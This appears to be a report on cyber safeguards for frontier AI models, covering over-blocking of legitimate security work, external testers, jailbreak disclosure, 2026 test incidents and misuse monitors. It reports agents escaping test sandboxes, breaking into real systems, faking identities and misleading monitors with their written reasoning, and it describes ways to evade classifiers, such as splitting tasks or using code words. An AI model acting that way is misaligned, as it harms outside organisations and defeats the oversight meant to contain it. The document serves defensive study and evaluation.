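Security professionals object that stricter safeguards also block them, and Anthropic and OpenAI both admit it. Anthropic set out to block a category that includes penetration testing on Fable 5. It also deliberately set the classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch. The new classifier in the June repair flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including for work with no direct connection to security.

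Few published measurements show how much the safeguards hinder legitimate work. The Fable 5 system card reports that the model refused only 0.01% of harmless requests through the API, but that test used single questions from 16 policy areas. It is weak evidence about long coding sessions, and a request that Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place would probably not have counted as a refusal. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks in a computer terminal, provides a better measurement. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on it than Mythos 5.1, and paddo reads Anthropic's footnote as attributing the gap to cyber safeguards on tasks unrelated to cyber. The two models have the same weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of the safeguards unusually well. It still doesn't measure how much they hinder defenders, whose work looks far more like an attack than ordinary programming does.

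The objection is strongest where the blocked help is available elsewhere. According to Anthropic, the behaviour it blocked in June involved routine defensive work that several other models could do. An attacker could switch to one of those models, while a programmer who wanted to use Fable 5 had to put up with more interruptions. The case for blocking is much better when a model can find flaws that no other widely available model can, because the attacker can't simply switch. Trusted access, which applies looser safeguards to customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, only partly resolves this conflict. Small organisations and independent researchers may find it hard to qualify, and a criminal may pass the check or steal an account that has passed it.

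Pass marks should therefore limit how often safeguards interrupt defensive work, measured at the same classifier settings as the red-team results. Otherwise a developer can improve its jailbreak figures just by blocking more. Anthropic has already changed what it allows once. Its safeguards for Fable 5.1 target the same risky exchanges as before, but the model may now look for vulnerabilities in source code.

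## Outside testers and the containment of cyber tests

Anthropic's own staff, hired firms, a government institute and bounty hunters all attacked Fable 5's safeguards. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought in embedded assessors, who work inside the company with much of the access an employee has. These groups differ in what they can see and how much they can tell the public afterwards.

| Tester | Access | Independence | Right to publish | Typical blind spot |
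|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Everything, including account records and models without safeguards | None | The company decides | Shares the assumptions of the people who built the safeguards |
| Hired firm | Whatever the contract provides, often for days or weeks | Depends on the developer for payment and repeat business | The contract decides | Anything outside the agreed task |
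| Government institute | Often models before release, sometimes with classifiers off | No commercial tie, but usually needs the developer's consent | Publishes its own findings; terms with developers vary | Short testing windows, little view of how the developer handles accounts |
| Embedded assessor | Internal tools, models and staff | Often a nonprofit, but the developer can end the access | Publishes its own conclusions; the developer may redact | Topics outside the agreed scope |
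| Bounty hunter | The public product, sometimes with extra restrictions | No employment tie; earns money per finding | A secrecy agreement usually forbids it | Attacks that need many accounts or heavy automation |

Outsiders have particular trouble testing how well a developer detects distributed attacks. A hired firm can spread an attack over ten accounts, but if the developer bans three of them, the firm doesn't learn whether investigators linked the three or caught each one separately. To find out, it would need the account records and the review queue, which only staff and perhaps embedded assessors can see.

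Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes a broader version of this argument. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that outsiders have usually received only the finished model, shortly before release. Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every deployment and how the company reacts to a warning. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, the worst test accident of 2026 mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no release test would have covered it.

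### Embedded assessors

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

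An earlier outside review had tighter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR, using only the report itself. Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), produced under the newer approach, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study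 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The subject probably explains part of the difference, since a developer's research speed is a commercial secret. Developers also keep secret how they catch attackers, with better justification. An assessor's public report on misuse detection would therefore probably omit much of its evidence, and readers would have to trust the assessor.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) disputes a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that its social ties would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published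 its terms, and the lack of a veto addresses part of the complaint, but the points about staffing and authority still stand.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

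It is doubtful that either arrangement will reveal much about safeguards against customer misuse. METR's published assessments at Anthropic cover research speed and misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Apollo is best known for tests of deception, Goodfire for studying the internal workings of models, and Transluce for tools that examine model behaviour. None of the four is known mainly for checking whether a developer notices an attack spread over many accounts. METR's access at Anthropic may be wide enough for such a check, but both organisations would have to agree to do one.

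### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

Someone outside these teams who finds a jailbreak has few places to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in August that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite way to do so. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and submit the finding, which the company grades by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

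Anthropic handles reports of cyber jailbreaks more openly. After the US government intervened over Fable 5, the company opened a reporting channel that anyone can use without signing an NDA. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, but researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company, and they may tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the weapons programme stayed closed even though its subject is at least as dangerous.

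Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products, which have no space for describing a jailbreak method. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

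Another problem is that developers score the reports about their own models. They like to advertise how well their models withstand attack, so they have a reason to score reports low. They may also have a legal reason not to answer a report, because a record that they knew of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. The evidence that these incentives affect decisions is mostly personal experience. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, finds that developers listen but dispute how severe the problems are and decide for themselves when to fix them.

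Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it, and details of the safeguards may help them find the next one. Anthropic also wants to protect commercially sensitive information about computing and training. Google argues instead that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool, because repairs take long-term work across several disciplines. The security argument supports a temporary embargo and longer secrecy for working prompts, but it is a poor argument for permanently barring a researcher from revealing that a repaired jailbreak existed.

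Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to limit NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts, so that researchers can describe a finding in general terms once it has been fixed or a set period has passed. They also want researchers to be free to tell governments and other affected developers. They recommend that developers keep reporting channels open all year, publish their severity rubrics, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is a first step toward a shared rubric, but developers that adopt it can still rate jailbreaks of their own models themselves.

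In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse, an independent body that would grade reports, warn every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and publish figures on how long repairs take. It would resemble the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process.

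A good software patch closes a flaw for everyone who installs it, but a new classifier may block one version of a jailbreak and miss a variation. Nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A clearinghouse would therefore have to keep some findings secret long after the embargo, and its files would be valuable to thieves. The clearinghouse would be most useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share such information, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking for public figures on how much they use the agreement.

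### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Testers can also cause harm. In a capability evaluation, the agent runs without its cyber safeguards while it attacks a target, so testers depend on the test environment to keep it away from real systems. In 2026, agents reached real systems during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI.

On 16 July, the AI hosting platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had detected the intrusion and analysed it largely with its own AI. The agents were OpenAI's, though neither company knew this yet.

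OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which agents exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that server to get online. They also used the server to pass messages between test runs that should have been separate. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories in search of material that would help them pass the test.

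The tasks themselves contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had no way to solve their task but had plenty of computing time kept looking for other ways to get the answer.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The package server crashed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and made repairs, but the leaders of the response did not know about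 the message board or grasp its significance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access on 8 July.

The June alert came two weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's main failure at that point was deciding to continue. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A new alert on 19 July started the investigation that connected the two cases the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

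OpenAI has since tightened network isolation and now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning during tests and training that involve tools. Staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is a false alarm. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved them with knowledge of this incident, so they may do worse on the next one.

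### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. Staff stopped all cyber tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve secret information. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environments connected to the internet.

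Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

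Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it failed to abort its task, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests were over. Sampling often misses rare events. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.99^6), and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. Even if the sample had included one, the review would have taken place too late to prevent the break-in.

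In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for a simulation. In September, Anthropic's alignment assessment partly withdrew that explanation. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection, and admits that it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

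The same written reasoning also misled new monitors that Anthropic was testing, which read a model's reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour. This is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's confidence in reading agents' reasoning, at least where the monitor has no independent evidence about the environment.

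Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules for its partners. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information.

### The UK institute's 19 unsanctioned actions

UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, because it wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

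In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which the institute tested in 43 runs. That rate of 21% does not measure the model's general tendency to misbehave. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. Some prompts also contained errors that made the task appear impossible without going outside its intended scope, and the agents had no explicit instruction about what they must not do online. However, a few agents misbehaved even when they had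 what they needed to solve the task properly.

The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify users the agents had contacted. The institute is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

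Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI had found the connection, and GitHub confirmed that the agents in the UK test had violated its terms of service. This evidence from other parties is hard to reconcile with the possibility, raised by some commentators according to the legal news service Out-Law, that the summer's incidents were publicity stunts for powerful models.

### A checklist for the test environment

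Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Together with the failures at OpenAI and UK AISI, they suggest the following checks:

- Block internet access by default and confirm the block from inside the sandbox before every test. Trace what each shared service can reach, since OpenAI's agents got out through a package server.
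- Make sure that every task has a solution within its scope and that no fictional target shares a name with a real organisation. State the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still works as a rule if somebody has left the connection open, whereas "you do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Log commands, reasoning and network traffic live. Give the monitor the scope of the exercise and let it block an action before it runs.
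- Name someone who can stop the test at any hour without asking the team that wants the results. An unexplained alert should be enough to stop it, and whoever approves a restart should know about all the earlier warnings.
- Decide in advance who will notify anyone affected and how soon, and put this in the contract with any outside firm.

The same precautions make sense when red-teamers test a product with its safeguards on, because a successful jailbreak may produce an agent that attacks any system it can reach.

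Isolation makes some tests less realistic, and a few need the internet. In such cases, Anthropic works out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time. Either approach depends on stopping such a run quickly. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and they then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Together, these steps could take an hour, about as long as the malicious package stayed on PyPI. A monitor that blocks a command before it runs is much safer, although it will sometimes interrupt a legitimate test.

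Notification is also urgent because victims may not know about the break-in. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and notified the affected organisations the following Monday. By the end of that week it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

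## Detecting misuse within one session

Once a model is on sale, developers run separate systems, called monitors, that score live traffic for misuse. Nearly all of that traffic is harmless, and checking it closely is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that using a comparably capable model to check every interaction could double the cost of the service. Developers therefore arrange their monitors in a cascade. A cheap check runs on all traffic, a stronger model assesses whatever the check flags, and people review a small part of what remains.

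### Probes and classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early Anthropic system in which one classifier checked the customer's prompts and another checked the model's replies. It refused 0.38% of production traffic and required 23% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways to evade this design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful question through a computer program, so that the prompt classifier treated it as ordinary code. An attacker could also have the model answer in code words, which the reply classifier could not recognize as harmful without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply alongside the prompt while the model is still writing. Red-teamers then found about half as many serious jailbreaks per attempt, but the computing required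 rose by 50%.

To reduce computation, they first ran a smaller classifier, about a third the size of the main one, which passed roughly 10% of traffic to the larger one. In the final version, a linear probe replaced the smaller classifier. The probe uses the language model's activations, which are long lists of numbers the model already computes to write the next word. It multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. On Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, this would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, some 21,000 times as many.

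A single odd word can produce a high score, so the system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier.

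| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 red-team attempts | Share of production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

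The strongest result is the reduction in compute, with the final system using about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. Its jailbreak rate was also lower, with one success in about 198,000 attempts compared with five in 569,000 for the previous system, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Red-teamers tested all four systems on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions. Cyber misuse is harder to detect because it resembles legitimate security work, but developers use the same basic design for it. According to SC Media, Fable 5's cyber safeguard first screens the model's activations, and then a classifier decides. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a first tier that mainly checks a conversation's topic. If the topic is cybersecurity or biology, a "safety reasoner", a language model trained on OpenAI's policies, determines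 which category of harm, if any, the reply falls into and can block it. Accounts that reach a risk threshold get deeper automated review, and a person reviews some of them.

A topic check sends almost all security work to the expensive second tier, including defenders' work, but attackers can't easily evade it by sounding harmless. A harm check sends less work on, but anything it wrongly clears never reaches the second tier.

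### Error rates on cyber traffic

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind give unusually detailed error rates for cyber monitors. They trained probes to spot offensive cyber requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with language models instructed to judge the same prompts. The table compares the probe they selected for further experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge.

| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
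|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | False alarm | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests buried in very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that escalate over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
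| Attacks disguised within a story | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Earlier probes had serious trouble with long prompts. The simplest kind averages its score over the whole prompt, so one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code barely changes the result. This kind of probe missed 99% of the buried attacks. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

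The cheapest arrangement that performed well combined the two monitors. It used the probe alone when the probe's score was very high or very low, and used Flash to classify the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts. This gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so Google's result, like Anthropic's, is stronger evidence of lower cost than of better detection.

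A cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage clears with high confidence. This makes the last two rows of the table worrying, because the probe did worst on deliberately disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop an adversary who adapts. Their probes also read only the model's input, so they may miss harm that an agent does in response to a harmless-looking prompt.

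### False alarms when attacks are rare

Three quantities describe how well a monitor works:

- Recall = harmful sessions flagged ÷ all harmful sessions
- False positive rate = harmless sessions flagged ÷ all harmless sessions
- Precision = harmful sessions flagged ÷ all sessions flagged

A monitor can have high recall and a low false positive rate but very low precision. Suppose a developer serves 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The monitor flags 90 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so its precision is 90 ÷ 10,089, or 0.9%. A second stage then keeps 95% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones.

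| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second stage | 85.5 | 500 | 14.6% |

If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per alert, the first stage alone would create about 2,500 hours of work. Adding the second stage would reduce that to about 146 hours but slightly lower recall, from 90% to 85.5%.

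The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that a session is harmful start at 1 to 9,999. Each stage multiplies them by the share of harmful sessions it keeps divided by the share of harmless ones it keeps. This ratio is 90 for the first stage and 19 for the second, so the final odds are about 0.17 to 1, or a probability of 14.6%. For half the alerts to be real, which means even odds, the developer would need a third stage that multiplied the odds by about six.

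The second stage's rates have to be measured on sessions that the first stage has already flagged, because harmless sessions that trigger one monitor often trigger another. If the second stage kept 30% of the false alerts instead of 5%, precision would be under 3%. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier gave better results than combining two classifiers. Two monitors that work differently may therefore work better together than two that are individually stronger.

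Precision also depends on how common attacks are. With 1,000 harmful sessions in the million, the same two stages would reach 63% precision. A developer never knows the true number of harmful sessions, and precision on a benchmark in which half the cases are harmful does not indicate the precision to expect in use.

A low false-alarm rate per exchange can still mean that many sessions are wrongly flagged. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges, an agent session of 100 exchanges has a 4.9% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.9995^100), assuming the errors are independent. The errors probably cluster, with a security researcher getting many and most programmers none. That would lower the share of sessions affected, but the researcher would be wrongly flagged more often.

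Anthropic says that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions trigger a fallback to a weaker model. The Hacker News (2026) rightly points out that this figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false positive rate. In the example above, that would mean up to 50,000 interrupted sessions. A developer can accept that when the response is automatic and mild, but it could not investigate 50,000 customers or fairly ban them.

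### Tasks built up step by step

A monitor that judges one message at a time can easily miss a task that an attacker has split into harmless-looking steps. The GTG-1002 operators divided their work among many sub-agents, but an attacker can also split a task within a single session by asking for a staff directory, then a polite email, then a web form.

Splitting a task into steps doesn't necessarily make an attack less effective. In an experiment in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a weaker model directed a stronger one through 12 tasks without revealing the overall goal. When the weaker model chose each step after seeing the last answer, the pair had a success rate of 64%. The stronger model had a success rate of 44% when it got the whole task directly, and the weaker model solved none of the tasks alone. When the steps were fixed in advance, the pair's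 success rate was only 28%. Twelve tasks is a small sample, but developers can't assume that hiding their purpose makes attackers much less effective.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor to detect this kind of attack. It reads the session from the beginning and checks whether the requests, taken together, serve a harmful goal. They also built a set of harmful agent tasks split into innocent-looking parts, and found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the goal harder to recognise.

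In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) used those tasks in a larger test at the University of Oxford. They set each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. A monitor that saw only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the split tasks. A sequential monitor, which read the whole session, caught 96%, reducing the misses by about four fifths. The simpler monitor probably did this well because an attack in pieces usually still contains a step that looks bad in itself, such as logging in with somebody else's password.

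Rereading the whole session at each step takes a lot of compute. In a session of 100 messages with 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 100,000 tokens, while one that starts from the beginning after every message processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 5.05 million. Developers can reduce the compute needed by storing the processed text between readings, or by running the monitor only when the agent is about to act. Small models also did reasonably well on split tasks, so the monitor need not be as capable as the agent.

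A sequential monitor takes a lot of compute, so its natural place in the cascade is the second stage, but a first stage that scores messages separately may never send it a task split across several messages. OpenAI's topic check looks better suited to flagging such tasks than a probe for overt harm, because the steps of a computer break-in usually still concern networks and passwords. A developer could also add up low suspicion scores across a session and send the session to the second stage once the total is high enough.

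The developer may also lack a complete session to read. OpenAI reports that some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so its monitor for misbehaving models can't join them into one record. A misuse monitor would presumably have the same problem. The customer's software controls how much history is sent, and an attacker can send very little. The developer then has to join evidence across sessions and accounts.

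### The harm window

Most tests give a monitor full credit for detecting a data theft even after the data has gone, when detection is of limited use. Pramod and colleagues therefore also scored when each monitor first raised a flag. They ran 17 monitor configurations on their benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. The transcripts cover split tasks and prompt injection, in which an agent reads and follows a malicious instruction hidden in an email or other outside text.

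Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the tool call that achieves the attacker's goal. In one 72-message example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25, where the window opens. It then collects passwords and logs in with them. At message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker, and the window closes. Only a first flag between messages 25 and 68, inclusive, earns credit. The median window was 10 messages for split tasks and 2 for injections.

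The table gives results for four of the monitors, all running on the open-weight model Gemma 4. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: recall | Split tasks: first flag in window | Injection: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
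| The agent's latest message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| Whole session; judges the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Whole session; judges the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Suspicious quotes that another model call picked out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

The content-based and action-based monitors performed almost the same on split tasks, but on injections the content-based monitor was close to chance. Harmless and harmful injection transcripts contain the same malicious instruction and differ in whether the agent follows it, so a monitor has to judge the agent's actions to tell them apart. Injection isn't customer misuse, but a developer that has to watch for both would do better with the action-based monitor, whose AUC on split tasks is less than 0.01 lower than the content-based monitor's.

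All the monitors had poor timing on split tasks. Even the best monitor put its first flag inside the window only half the time, and almost all the lost credit came from flags that were too early. Pramod and colleagues checked 21 early flags and found that many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Accepting flags up to four messages before the window raised scores by 14 to 27 percentage points for the monitors they tested this on.

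For a developer trying to stop attacks, flagging a harmful session early is much less bad than flagging it late. The limit on false alarms already accounts for harmless customers, so flagging a real attacker early doesn't inconvenience any more of them. But an early flag gives a reviewer little evidence, since people look up a company's staff portal for many reasons. One solution is to monitor the session more closely after an early flag and wait for a harmful action before blocking anything.

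Pramod and colleagues also tested the monitors on copies of the split-task transcripts, changed so that the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done harm. With most of the underlying models, the action-based monitors still flagged 28 to 48% of these copies. If the monitor is used for blocking, these flags are mistakes, because there is nothing left to block. They may still be useful to an investigator who wants to know what a customer has been attempting, provided that the alert records the refusal.

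These results probably overstate how well the monitors work. A single Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tool outputs, and no attacker was trying to evade the monitor. Language models also labelled where the harm begins in the split tasks, and two of them chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 transcripts checked. When Pramod and colleagues set the thresholds on separate data, as a developer would have to, the timing scores on split tasks fell by about 12 points on average. The 10% allowance for false alarms is also high. In the example of a million sessions, it would produce 99,990 false alerts alongside about 95 true ones, which is tolerable only if another automated stage follows.

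### Choosing a threshold

A monitor flags a session when the session's score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also interrupts more defenders. If a penetration tester and a criminal send the same words, a monitor that has only those words to go on must flag both or neither, so its recall on such requests equals its false positive rate.

The developer then has to weigh stopping attackers against helping defenders. Suppose 10,000 defenders and 10 attackers ask for the same exploit. Blocking the request makes sense if stopping one attacker is worth turning away 1,000 defenders. That is plausible for an attack on an unknown flaw in software that hospitals run, but clearly not for a scan that any free tool can do. The threshold should therefore depend on the possible damage, as it roughly does in Anthropic's four categories of cyber work.

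When Kramár and colleagues at Google added up errors, they gave one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic the same weight as 10 points of missed attacks or 25 points of false alarms on harmless security questions. Some weighting like this is reasonable because attacks are very rare. But it gives the least weight to false alarms that affect defenders, and the probe raised false alarms on harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as on ordinary coding requests. The data used to choose the threshold contained no harmless security questions, so their weight affected only the final score.

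Anthropic instead chose a large safety margin for Fable 5, but a developer can correct such a choice after launch. In August 2026, an update to the separate biology safeguards cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fewer fallbacks are an improvement only if the safeguards still catch about the same share of misuse.

More context can separate legitimate from harmful activity when a better threshold can't. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful penetration testing differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. Customers can lie about both, as GTG-1002's operators did, but what the agent does later is harder to fake. A tester and a thief may both break into a mail server, but the tester has much less reason to export every mailbox. Waiting for the export before raising an alert makes the alert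 more reliable but gives the thief more time.

Developers can adjust the threshold before a session begins, based on what they know about the customer. OpenAI's stricter setting for higher-risk accounts, for instance, refuses most dual-use requests. Developers can also use several thresholds within a session. A low score triggers closer monitoring, which a defender flagged by mistake may never notice. A higher score switches the session to a weaker model, and only the highest leads to a block and human review.

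## Linking misuse across many accounts

Lowering the threshold of a monitor that checks one session at a time isn't enough to catch an attack spread across accounts. An attacker might use one account to ask for a summary of a network log, another for help with a login script, and a third for a faster way to copy a database. Programmers routinely make requests like these, so a threshold low enough to flag the three accounts would also flag programmers.

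In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much attackers gain by splitting a task. They assembled 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. In the attack, a weak model broke each question into harmless-looking parts, sent them to a stronger model and combined the answers. GPT-5 refused nearly all the original questions, so asking it directly gave a score of only 1.3%. But it answered 48.3% of the parts, and the attack scored 45 to 51%, depending on the version. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the real gain is only about half as large as these figures suggest.

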